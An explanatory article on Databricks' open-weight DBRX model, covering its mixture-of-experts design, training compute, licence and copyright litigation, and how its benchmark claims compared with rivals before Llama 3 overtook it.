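# DBRX: Databricks' open language model, its benchmark claims and its displacement by Llama 3

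## What DBRX was and why a data company trained it

DBRX is a large language model that the American data company Databricks released on 27 March 2024. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Databricks reported that DBRX beat the leading open-weight models of the time, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok-1, as well as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Meta released the stronger Llama 3 on 18 April. Databricks later moved from training large models from scratch to serving and customising other companies' models.

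Databricks is a San Francisco company that sells software organisations use to store, process and analyse their data. It acquired most of its skill in training models by buying MosaicML, a start-up founded in 2020 whose tools let companies train models on their own data. Databricks (2023) announced the purchase on 26 June 2023 and valued it at about $1.3 billion, including staff retention packages. MosaicML had 62 employees, according to Fortune (2023), so the price was about $21 million per employee. Databricks (2023) announced on 19 July that the deal was complete.

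MosaicML brought Databricks two open-weight models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, with roughly 7 and 30 billion parameters. TechRepublic's *Databricks Gains MosaicML and Its Generative AI for $1.3 Billion* noted that they joined Databricks' own earlier models, Dolly 1 and 2. The team that made MPT then led the work on DBRX.

### The two versions and the tests

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text to predict only the next token (a word or part of a word). They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to produce an instruct model that answers requests. Databricks released both versions, DBRX Base and DBRX Instruct, and most of the launch scores are for DBRX Instruct.

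Databricks put three tests in its headline chart. MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and a solution counts only if the code runs and passes automatic checks. Databricks reported the share the model solved on its first attempt. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. All three tests have fixed right answers, so they are easy to run and their results are easy to compare, but they cover little of what people ask a chatbot to do.

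Two other tests are meant to reflect ordinary use more closely. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators use the votes to rank the models. Arena-Hard uses a GPT-4 model instead of human voters. For each of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, it compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. This gives a result quickly, but the result depends on one model's preferences.

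### How the mixture of experts works

Like nearly all language models, DBRX is a transformer. Text passes through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part relates each token to the tokens before it. The feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. In a conventional, or "dense", model, every token uses every parameter.

A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward part of the model. Instead of one large block, each layer of DBRX has 16 smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores all 16 for each token. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other twelve stay idle. The layer then combines the four outputs, a step Techzine described as aggregation, and passes the result to the next layer, where another router makes a new selection. Nobody assigns the experts a subject, so any division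 of labour among them develops during training.

A model of this kind therefore has two parameter counts, total and active. Databricks' launch post, *Introducing DBRX*, reports 132 billion total parameters, of which 36 billion are active for any one token. Each token uses four of the sixteen experts, but the active share is 27 percent rather than 25 because every token also uses the attention layers and other shared parts. If the experts hold E billion parameters and the shared parts S billion, then S + E = 132 and S + E/4 = 36, so the experts hold about 128 billion and the shared parts about 4 billion.

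Mixtral and Grok-1 are also mixtures of experts, with 8 experts and 2 chosen per token. They too use a quarter of their experts at a time. Databricks divided the feed-forward part more finely, and advertised the result as "65x" more possible combinations of experts. The figure comes from counting the ways to make the selection:

- 4 experts out of 16: (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1,820
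- 2 experts out of 8: (8 × 7) / (2 × 1) = 28
- 1,820 / 28 = 65

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts the combinations of experts available to a router at a single layer and doesn't measure quality. Databricks wrote that the finer division improved the model, but the launch post included no comparison that isolated the effect.

Databricks' published experiments test the training recipe as a whole. A small member of the DBRX family, with 7.7 billion total and 2.2 billion active parameters, scored 30.5 percent on the Gauntlet, the company's own collection of more than 30 tasks. MPT-7B had scored 30.9 percent with 3.7 times as much computation. Databricks also trained a dense model of MPT-7B's size on the new DBRX data, and it reached 32.1 percent after half as many tokens as MPT-7B had used. This suggests that better data, perhaps helped by a tokenizer that splits text into fewer tokens,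 roughly halved the computation needed. The mixture of experts accounts for most of the rest of the gain, though the comparison is rough because the scores do not quite match.

### How much computation went into it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A standard approximation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four.

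Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. The estimate is then:

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The calculation should use the active parameter count, since inactive experts do no arithmetic. Using all 132 billion parameters would overstate the total by a factor of almost four.

Databricks used 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips and said the main work, from pretraining through post-training to safety testing, took three months. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that, an assumed but ordinary rate, the computation would have taken a little over three weeks, which is consistent with that schedule.

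By the same formula, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of DBRX's total. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 81 large models and found that most of those with downloadable weights had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. DBRX was a large training run for an open-weight model, but it did not remain large by the standards of the whole industry for long. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold more than 38 times DBRX's total.

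### Why Databricks trained it

Databricks was open about its commercial purpose, writing in the launch post that it built models like DBRX to establish a process customers could use to train their own. In a press release the same day, Databricks (2024) promised that companies would no longer have to rely on "a small handful of closed models". Customers could train a model of DBRX's class from scratch with the same tools, or continue training one of Databricks' partly trained versions on their own data. The launch post also named the commercial Databricks product used at each stage of the work, from governing and cleaning the training data to logging the experiments.

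Databricks trained DBRX for the same reason it had bought MosaicML. Many companies wanted language models trained on their internal data but did not want to hand that data to an AI company. MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* gives this as the reason MosaicML suited a data management firm. Databricks already held the data, and MosaicML could train models on it.

On the day of the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the case more bluntly in *DBRX*, calling a good model "the best lead generator for a growing business", meaning a way to attract potential customers. He argued that a strong model trained on Databricks' own infrastructure would show buyers that the company's computing was worth its premium, and that customers who already kept their data with Databricks had little reason to move it elsewhere for training.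 He also thought Databricks could gain business from the shortage of AI chips at the time by supplying them to firms unwilling to sign long contracts, though he expected that advantage to fade with the shortage. He cited Dolly as a precedent because he thought it had brought in interest even though the model was "meh".

Lambert offered no sales figures, so this is an informed outsider's reading, though it agrees with what Databricks said about itself. If Lambert is right, DBRX could justify its cost without earning much directly, as long as potential buyers noticed it.

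### Objections to the release

Databricks called DBRX open, and the first complaints were about that description. "Open source" normally means a licence that lets people use the software for any purpose, such as Apache 2.0, which covers Grok-1. Databricks (2024) wrote its own licence for DBRX, the Databricks Open Model License. It grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, including commercially, subject to conditions.

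The licence's most restrictive condition forbids using DBRX, anything derived from it, or any of its output "to improve any other large language model". Developers often train smaller models on the answers of stronger ones, and the licence allows this only if the model being improved is itself a version of DBRX. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before DBRX's release had to ask Databricks for a separate licence, which Databricks could refuse. A company that passed that mark later would not need one. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy and make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Anyone who sues Databricks claiming that DBRX infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.

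Synthedia's *Databricks Claims a Performance Lead with a New Open LLM* said that DBRX was not open source, and asked why anyone would accept the risk of a restrictive licence when Grok-1 was available. It nicknamed the 700-million-user clause the "TikTok exclusion". Hackster's *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM* called the model "semi-open source". Lambert was surprised at how restrictive the terms were. He recognised the user threshold from Meta's Llama licence, and suspected that the ban on training with outputs had not come from the research team, since the people he knew at MosaicML did not want it. Neither clause would have mattered much to most businesses, which wanted to run the model or adapt it to their own data. The output ban mainly affected researchers and rival model developers.

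Hardware was a more practical obstacle. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that DBRX needed at least four H100 chips. The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation, but all 132 billion parameters must stay in memory because any expert may be needed for the next token. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 264 gigabytes. An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes, so three are too few and four leave some memory for running the model. Customers without such machines could pay to use DBRX on Databricks' servers, which suited the company's purpose.

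The third and longest-lasting complaint was about the training data. MosaicML had named the datasets behind its MPT models. For DBRX, Databricks described the 12 trillion tokens only as carefully curated text and code, and the model card, as reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *databricks-dbrx-base*, is no more specific. Simon Willison (2024), in *Annotated DBRX system prompt*, examined the system prompt used in the public demonstration, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It stated that DBRX's training had included no copyrighted books, song lyrics or news articles. A comment in the source code just above that line called the statement "likely not entirely accurate". The developers explained that the model's answers tended to present everything it knew about as part of its training data, when sometimes the data had included only references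 to a work. They added the line to correct those answers, so it is poor evidence either way about what the data contained.

Databricks eventually gave a partial answer on this point in court. On 8 March 2024, shortly before DBRX's release, a group of authors sued MosaicML and Databricks over the MPT models and Books3, a collection of books that they describe as pirated. In a joint letter to the court, *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025), Databricks said that it had not trained DBRX on Books3 or on RedPajama-Books, a larger dataset containing it, and that DBRX's data mix differed from MPT's. The authors replied that these were only two of many possible sources of pirated books.

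They later added a claim that Databricks had copied their books while developing DBRX, without alleging that the books were in the final training set. Databricks argued that copying at such an early stage could not make the model an infringement. In *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed. He held that the strength of the connection between the copying and the model was a matter for evidence, and that Databricks might still win on it. The following month, Databricks and MosaicML admitted in their *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026) that MosaicML had trained MPT-7B and MPT-30B on RedPajama-Books, which they defend as fair use. They denied using the authors' works to develop DBRX, and admitted that Databricks has never publicly identified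 the model's specific training data. According to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), the court will hear both sides' requests for a ruling without trial on 18 December 2026, and has set no trial date.

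## The benchmark claims and how they held up

On launch day, Databricks wrote that DBRX set a new standard among "established open LLMs", surpassed GPT-3.5, and was competitive with the commercial models Gemini 1.0 Pro, from Google, and Mistral Medium. Databricks ran its own tests of DBRX. It took most of the Llama 2 and Mixtral scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and measured the rest itself. The Grok-1 figures came from xAI and the GPT-3.5 figures from OpenAI.

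The table gives Databricks' published scores in percent. Where Databricks listed two versions of a rival, it shows the better one.

| Test | DBRX Instruct | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral | Grok-1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.7 | 69.8 (base) | 71.9 (base) | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| HumanEval | 70.1 | 32.2 (chat) | 54.8 (instruct) | 63.2 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 66.9 or 72.8 | 54.1 (base) | 61.1 (instruct) | 62.9 | 57.1 |
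| ARC-Challenge | 68.9 | 67.3 (base) | 70.1 (instruct) | – | – |
| WinoGrande | 81.8 | 83.7 (base) | 81.7 (base) | – | 81.6 |
| Gauntlet | 66.8 | 56.4 (base) | 60.7 (instruct) | – | – |

DBRX lost on two benchmarks. Mixtral Instruct beat it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the base version of Llama 2 beat it on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Databricks still wrote in its launch post that DBRX Instruct "surpasses all chat or instruction finetuned models on standard benchmarks", which the ARC-Challenge result contradicts. The error is minor, since DBRX beat Mixtral Instruct on the other five tests in the Hugging Face average.

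The two GSM8K scores come from two versions of the same test software. Hugging Face used an old version that sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer, and Databricks ran DBRX on that version too, to make the comparison fair. On the corrected version, DBRX rose from 66.9 to 72.8 percent and Llama 2 70B Chat from 26.7 to 48.4. Databricks used the lower DBRX score against open models and the higher one against commercial models, and explained this in a footnote. Both DBRX scores were higher than GPT-3.5's listed 57.1 percent.

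### How outsiders tested DBRX

Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems matching GSM8K in style and difficulty, kept them private, and ran about 60 models on both sets. The worst-affected model scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. DBRX Instruct scored 73.0 percent on GSM8K and 72.6 on the new problems, so there is no sign that memorised answers inflated its result. The 73.0 is also close to Databricks' higher figure, which suggests that the lower one understated the model's ability.

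On 19 April 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a broader test called Arena-Hard in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The group sorted 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into the Chatbot Arena site into more than 4,000 topics and had GPT models rate the prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. It then drew two prompts at random from each of 250 highly rated topics.

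GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse, and assessed every pair twice with the order swapped, because a judge may favour the first answer. LMSYS converted the verdicts into an estimated win rate, so a score of 50 means a model is level with the old GPT-4. LMSYS also calculated a 95 percent interval for each score by repeatedly resampling the verdicts.

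Ion Stoica, one of the test's authors, co-founded Databricks, and LMSYS thanked the company's chief technology officer, Matei Zaharia, for feedback. Stoica also co-wrote the later conference paper on the method, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (2025), with Li, Chiang and others. Any favouritism would presumably have helped DBRX, but its result was unfavourable.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a second test of open-ended answers, came from a group that included researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. Databricks had thanked its "friends" at AI2 in the launch post, a much looser tie than Stoica's. The test used 1,024 difficult tasks selected from logs of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer from 1 to 10, using a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. The paper also listed Chatbot Arena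 ratings, which are based on human votes, from the site's 20 May 2024 ranking for hard English prompts.

| Model | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Chatbot Arena rating | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.1 (33.6–38.3) | 1143 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 24.8 (23.2–26.8) | – | – |
| DBRX Instruct | 23.9 (22.5–25.4) | 1106 | 48.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 (21.1–25.1) | 1114 | 47.8 |
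| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 23.3 (21.1–25.6) | 1105 | 42.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 18.9 (17.3–21.0) | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 18.1 (16.4–19.3) | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 11.6 (10.0–13.0) | 1070 | 39.2 |

The Arena-Hard intervals understate the uncertainty because they do not cover the choice of judge. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 24.8 to 34.7, while Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight model that had been level with DBRX under GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 23.1 to 46.6. Models that tie under one judge can therefore be far apart under another. LMSYS gave no Claude-judged score for DBRX. It found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts agreed much better with human votes, which is a reason to prefer them.

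### Llama 2

Databricks' claim that DBRX beat Llama 2 held up on all of these tests. DBRX scored twice as high as Llama 2 70B Chat on Arena-Hard and almost 10 points higher on WildBench. On Scale AI's new mathematics problems, DBRX Instruct solved 72.6 percent and the base version of Llama 2 70B solved 54.4 percent. The difference was smaller among human voters on Chatbot Arena, where DBRX's 36-point lead means it would win about 55 percent of votes against Llama 2.

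The widest gap in the launch tables was in programming, where DBRX scored 70.1 percent and Llama 2 scored 32.2. DBRX also narrowly beat the 67.8 percent that Meta reported for CodeLlama-70B Instruct, its version of Llama 2 specialised for code.

By March 2024, Llama 2 was easy to beat. Meta had released it in July 2023 and trained it on far less text, so, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, the comparison was uneven. This did not matter to a company choosing a model then, but it makes the result weak evidence of how good Databricks' methods were.

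### Mixtral

Mixtral was the more serious rival, and the evidence comparing it with DBRX is mixed. DBRX led on most of the tests with fixed answers, by only 1.8 points on MMLU but by 15.3 on HumanEval and 6.1 on the Gauntlet. Databricks chose the Gauntlet's tasks, but it ran both models on them with the same software. On HumanEval, Databricks measured 36.7 percent for Mixtral's base version but published the higher score of 40.2 percent that Mistral had reported in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024).

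Mistral's paper also gives Mixtral 74.4 percent on GSM8K, which is higher than any score for DBRX. But Mistral had the model answer each question eight times and kept the most common answer, while Databricks allowed one attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran both instruct models under the same conditions and found DBRX 7 points ahead on GSM8K. On the new problems, the lead grew to almost 10 points because Mixtral's score fell by 3.

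DBRX's lead over Mixtral disappeared on open-ended requests. The two models were half a point apart on Arena-Hard, well within the confidence intervals, and human voters ranked Mixtral slightly higher. On WildBench, DBRX scored slightly higher when GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer on its own, but Mixtral scored slightly higher when GPT-4 Turbo compared answers with those of three reference models.

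DBRX's weak result on Arena-Hard is surprising. Lin and colleagues classified more than 57 percent of the benchmark's prompts as coding and debugging, where Databricks had reported its widest margin over Mixtral. A likely reason for the result is that Arena-Hard prompts are longer and messier than HumanEval tasks, and the judge also considers how well a model has understood the request and explained its answer.

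Post-training may account for some of the difference. Lambert noticed on launch day that Databricks had not said whether it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, and he expected a version with it to follow. Starling-LM-7B-beta, an open-weight model with only 7 billion parameters, tied with DBRX at 23.0 on Arena-Hard. A small model can evidently do well on this kind of test if its developers tune it for conversation. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly on DBRX, for example by giving its base model different post-training.

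Databricks' own staff had doubts about standard tests. Lambert quoted Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, saying on a podcast that he did not believe "any of these eval metrics capture what we care about". Frankle's team also read the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts during training to see whether they changed.

The near-tie in conversation mattered because Mixtral was much cheaper to run. It has 47 billion total parameters to DBRX's 132 billion, and Lambert put its active parameters at about a third of DBRX's. He called DBRX the best open model "on absolute performance" but thought Mixtral was probably still the most efficient. Databricks agreed that Mixtral generated text faster, and presented DBRX's slower speed as a tradeoff for higher quality. The outside tests support the claim of higher quality in mathematics. But a company that wanted a general chatbot could have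 had about the same quality from Mixtral with roughly a third of the memory.

### Grok-1

Databricks could not run Grok-1 because xAI's release was not yet in a format its test software could read, so it used xAI's own figures. On MMLU, DBRX led by only 0.7 points, which is too little to rank two models tested by different companies. The GSM8K scores also came from different set-ups, since xAI showed its model eight worked examples before each question and Databricks showed five.

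The comparison probably also mixed a base model with an instruct model. xAI had released Grok-1 as a base model, while the DBRX scores were for DBRX Instruct, and the launch tables had no column for DBRX Base. Lambert complained of "a little bit of weirdness" about when Databricks was comparing base models and when it was comparing instruct models, but he did not think it changed the outcome.

Comparing instruct models with base models affects the results of some tests more than others. Mixtral's HumanEval score rose by 14.6 points between its base and instruct versions, twice DBRX's 6.9-point lead over Grok-1, so post-training alone could explain that lead. Post-training cannot explain the mathematics result, because when Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of DBRX on GSM8K, the base model scored 73.1 percent and the instruct model 73.0.

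Grok-1 is missing from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Scale AI's results and the scores that Lin and colleagues published. This may be partly because it had 2.4 times as many parameters as DBRX and was expensive to run. Databricks' claim about Grok-1 is therefore the least tested of the four. DBRX roughly matched Grok-1 on general knowledge and probably beat it at mathematics, with far fewer parameters.

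### GPT-3.5

The GPT-3.5 claim was the most widely repeated. Techzine stated it as fact in a headline, while The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Databricks Claims Its Open Source Foundational LLM Outsmarts GPT-3.5*, attributed it to the company. The claim also needs the most qualification. Databricks says in its opening paragraph that DBRX surpasses GPT-3.5 "according to our measurements", but the GPT-3.5 scores in the table are OpenAI's, from the 2023 paper that introduced GPT-4. OpenAI had since updated the model several times under the name GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the version in the paper was no longer available.

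Databricks tested the then-current GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few benchmarks, with mixed results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers another model grades out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.58 and DBRX 8.39. Databricks reported the GPT-3.5 Turbo score in a footnote and left the GPT-3.5 cell in the table blank. The gap between the two scores is larger than the stated margins of error, but MT-Bench is poor at telling models apart. LMSYS found that the benchmark could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs LMSYS examined.

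Databricks' other direct comparisons mostly favoured DBRX:

- **Retrieval.** Each model received ten passages from Wikipedia along with a question, much as a company chatbot might receive pages from internal documents. DBRX answered 60.0 percent correctly on one question set and 55.0 on another, against 57.7 and 53.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral was within a point of DBRX on both.
- **Long inputs.** DBRX was ahead by 59.5 percent to 45.0 when the input was about 8,000 tokens long, and by more on shorter ones. At 16,000 tokens, the most GPT-3.5 Turbo could accept, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 31.7 to 27.0.
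- **SQL, the standard language for querying databases.** Databricks wrote that DBRX had surpassed GPT-3.5 Turbo in early use within its own products and was "challenging GPT-4 Turbo". It published no figures for this.

Outside tests show that DBRX's lead over GPT-3.5 depended on which version of GPT-3.5 was tested. In the launch table, DBRX led GPT-3.5 on GSM8K by almost 16 points. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo between April and July 2024, it scored 76.0 percent, 3 points above DBRX. On their new problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 75.0 to 72.6, a gap that could be due to chance.

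The Arena-Hard results support the same conclusion. DBRX clearly beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest in date to OpenAI's paper. It tied with the January 2024 version, the newest when DBRX came out, and the two were one point apart in ratings based on human votes. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not improve steadily between versions, since the November 2023 version also did clearly worse than DBRX.

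WildBench is the exception, with DBRX almost 7 points ahead of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Answer length may have contributed, since model judges tend to prefer longer answers. On Arena-Hard, DBRX's answers averaged 415 tokens and GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 329. LMSYS found that instructing GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things thoroughly raised its Arena-Hard score from 23.2 to 29.9, well above DBRX's.

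Databricks was therefore right about the version of GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's paper. A customer considering replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2024 could expect DBRX to be about as good overall and somewhat better at answering questions from supplied documents.

Databricks was more cautious in comparing DBRX with other commercial models. It called DBRX "competitive" with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral Medium. On Arena-Hard, DBRX scored 23.9, ahead of Gemini 1.0 Pro at 17.8 but well behind Mistral Medium at 31.9. Databricks did not claim that DBRX matched GPT-4. Even GPT-4's 2023 scores were far ahead of DBRX's on MMLU, at 86.4 percent, and on GSM8K, at 92.0 percent. DBRX led only on HumanEval, by 70.1 to 67.0.

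### Whether DBRX was the best open model

Databricks limited its claim to "established" open models without saying which ones counted. The launch tables left out Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in early February 2024, about seven weeks before DBRX. Qwen scored 36.1 on Arena-Hard, 12 points more than DBRX and far outside the confidence intervals. It also led by almost 8 points on WildBench and by 37 rating points among human voters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an older and easier set of 805 requests, Lin and colleagues listed length-corrected scores of 36.6 percent for Qwen and 25.4 percent for DBRX.

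All four are tests of conversation, DBRX's weakest area, and none shows which model was better on MMLU or HumanEval. Still, a reader of the launch post would not have learned that such a strong competitor existed. Qwen was a dense model with 72 billion parameters, so it needed about twice as much computation per token as DBRX but only a little over half the memory.

Lambert's launch-day review did not mention Qwen either. He had tried DBRX and found it solid, below GPT-4 and not too wordy, though only average at a game of writing with words that all start with the same letter. He thought it "pretty clear" that DBRX would be the best model with downloadable weights, and invited readers to guess where it would land on Chatbot Arena. By 20 May, its rating on hard English prompts was below those of Qwen and Mixtral, which were already available when he wrote.

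## How DBRX lost its lead to Llama 3

Databricks released DBRX on 27 March 2024. That day, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the top open spot was "changing hands really fast", and within two weeks Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, was ahead of DBRX. On 9 April, Willison (2024) reported that Command R+ ranked sixth on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, higher than any other open-weight model and one version of GPT-4. Mistral followed with Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger successor to the Mixtral model in Databricks' launch tables, and Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April.

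DBRX probably never held the lead. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat came out before it and did better in conversation. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, 77.4 percent to 73.7 percent, in a table of model scores on Hugging Face (2024). DBRX was ahead on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and some other tests in that table, so Databricks could have argued that DBRX was better on questions with fixed answers.

### The April releases

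The table below compares DBRX with four open-weight models released in the three weeks after it. The Arena-Hard scores are from LMSYS. The Chatbot Arena ratings are from the Hugging Face table and cover votes on all kinds of prompts.

| Model | Total parameters | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Chatbot Arena, 26 April | Chatbot Arena, 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 41.1 (38.6–43.5) | 1207 | 1203 |
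| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 141 billion | 36.4 (33.7–39.3) | 1147 | 1144 |
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 33.1 (31.0–35.3) | 1192 | 1189 |
| DBRX Instruct | 132 billion | 23.9 (22.5–25.4) | 1102 | 1103 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 20.6 (18.1–22.4) | 1146 | 1154 |

Command R+ was 86 rating points ahead of DBRX in mid-May, which means it would win about 62 percent of votes between the two. It scored almost the same as DBRX on MMLU, so its advantage was in conversation. But Cohere's licence ruled out commercial use, so Command R+ was not a free alternative to DBRX for Databricks' business customers.

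Mixtral 8x22B came out before Llama 3 and was a more direct replacement for DBRX. It was also a mixture of experts and needed only slightly more memory. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, without the restrictions in DBRX's licence. It matched or beat DBRX on all six tests in the Hugging Face average, scoring 77.8 percent on MMLU and 82.0 on GSM8K against DBRX's 73.7 and 66.9. Databricks had advertised DBRX's finer division into 16 experts per layer, but this was not enough to keep it ahead of Mixtral 8x22B, which had 8.

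Snowflake, Databricks' main rival in data storage and analysis, released a mixture-of-experts model called Arctic later in April. It had 480 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It did not do better than DBRX, scoring 17.6 on Arena-Hard.

### What Meta released

Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both are dense models, and Meta trained each on more than 15 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as it used for Llama 2. The table compares the instruct versions' scores from Meta's model card with DBRX's launch scores, all in percent.

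| Test | DBRX Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 |
| HumanEval | 70.1 | 62.2 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | 72.8 | 79.6 | 93.0 |

Llama 3 70B outscored DBRX by 8 points on general knowledge, almost 12 on programming and 20 on mathematics. Llama 3 8B, with a sixteenth of DBRX's total parameters, scored lower than DBRX on general knowledge and programming but higher on mathematics.

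Each company tested its own model, and Meta gave Llama 3 eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, while Databricks gave DBRX five. The Hugging Face table allows a closer comparison, because its figures for DBRX and Llama 2 match those that Databricks' launch post reported from the older test software. If its Llama 3 figures come from the same software, the 70B model's GSM8K score was 85.4 percent to DBRX's 66.9, and the 8B model's lead over DBRX shrinks to less than 2 points. Averaged over all six tests, the 70B model scored 77.9 and DBRX 74.5. DBRX still did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

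Meta did not include DBRX in its comparisons when it released Llama 3. For its human evaluation, Meta assembled 1,800 prompts covering 12 kinds of use, such as coding, summarising and creative writing, and kept them from the teams building the models. Annotators compared the 70B model's answers with those of three commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5. According to Prompting Guide's *Llama 3*, the benchmark charts compared the smaller model with Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, and the larger with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet. DBRX was only three weeks old, which might explain its absence. But Meta's July technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also left DBRX out of its main results table, which did include Mixtral 8x22B.

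Llama 3's licence was no more permissive than DBRX's, so it does not explain why Llama 3 overtook DBRX. Both licences banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and both required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Meta also required users to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3".

### Why Llama 3 was stronger

One explanation is training compute. The formula that gave 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DBRX gives these totals for Llama 3:

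- Llama 3 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta therefore used about 2.4 times as much computation to train the 70B model as Databricks used for DBRX. The model card reports that training the 70B model took 6.4 million H100 hours. The estimate is plausible because it implies that the chips ran at about 27 percent of their peak speed.

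The raw ratio probably overstates Meta's advantage. Databricks estimated that a mixture of experts needs about half as much training compute as a dense model of the same quality. If so, DBRX's training was equivalent to about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP of dense training, and Meta used only about a fifth more than that. Databricks based its estimate on much smaller models, and one of its comparisons was with a Llama 2 model trained on different data, so the saving may have been smaller for DBRX.

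Greater compute cannot explain why the 8B model beat DBRX at school mathematics and in human votes, because Meta trained it with little more than a quarter of the compute used for DBRX.

Better training data is a likely reason Llama 3 overtook DBRX. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, and says the architecture changed little. Meta used Llama 2 to label web documents by quality, then trained classifiers on those labels to select text for Llama 3. It also tested different mixtures of sources on small models before choosing one, and included four times as much code as in Llama 2's data. Databricks had improved its data too, but neither company released its dataset, so outsiders cannot compare the two directly.

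Meta also trained the 8B model for far longer than usual for its size. Under a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed compute budget, a model with 8 billion parameters would be trained on about 200 billion tokens. Meta used 75 times that and reported that the model was still improving. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training but would have cost more to run.

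The other difference was post-training. Meta used more than 10 million human-annotated examples and several methods that train a model towards the answers people prefer. It reported that this preference training also improved reasoning and coding, because a model can often produce a correct solution but not reliably choose it over wrong ones. Databricks had also collected human feedback on DBRX, but it is unclear how it used that feedback in training.

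Post-training seems to have mattered more for the 8B Llama 3 model than for the 70B. The 70B base model already scored 79.5 percent on MMLU, almost 6 points above DBRX Instruct, so most of its lead in general knowledge came from pretraining. The 8B model had less general knowledge than DBRX and was worse at programming, so its lead on Chatbot Arena most likely came from post-training. That lead was 51 points in mid-May, which means the 8B model would win about 57 percent of votes between the two.

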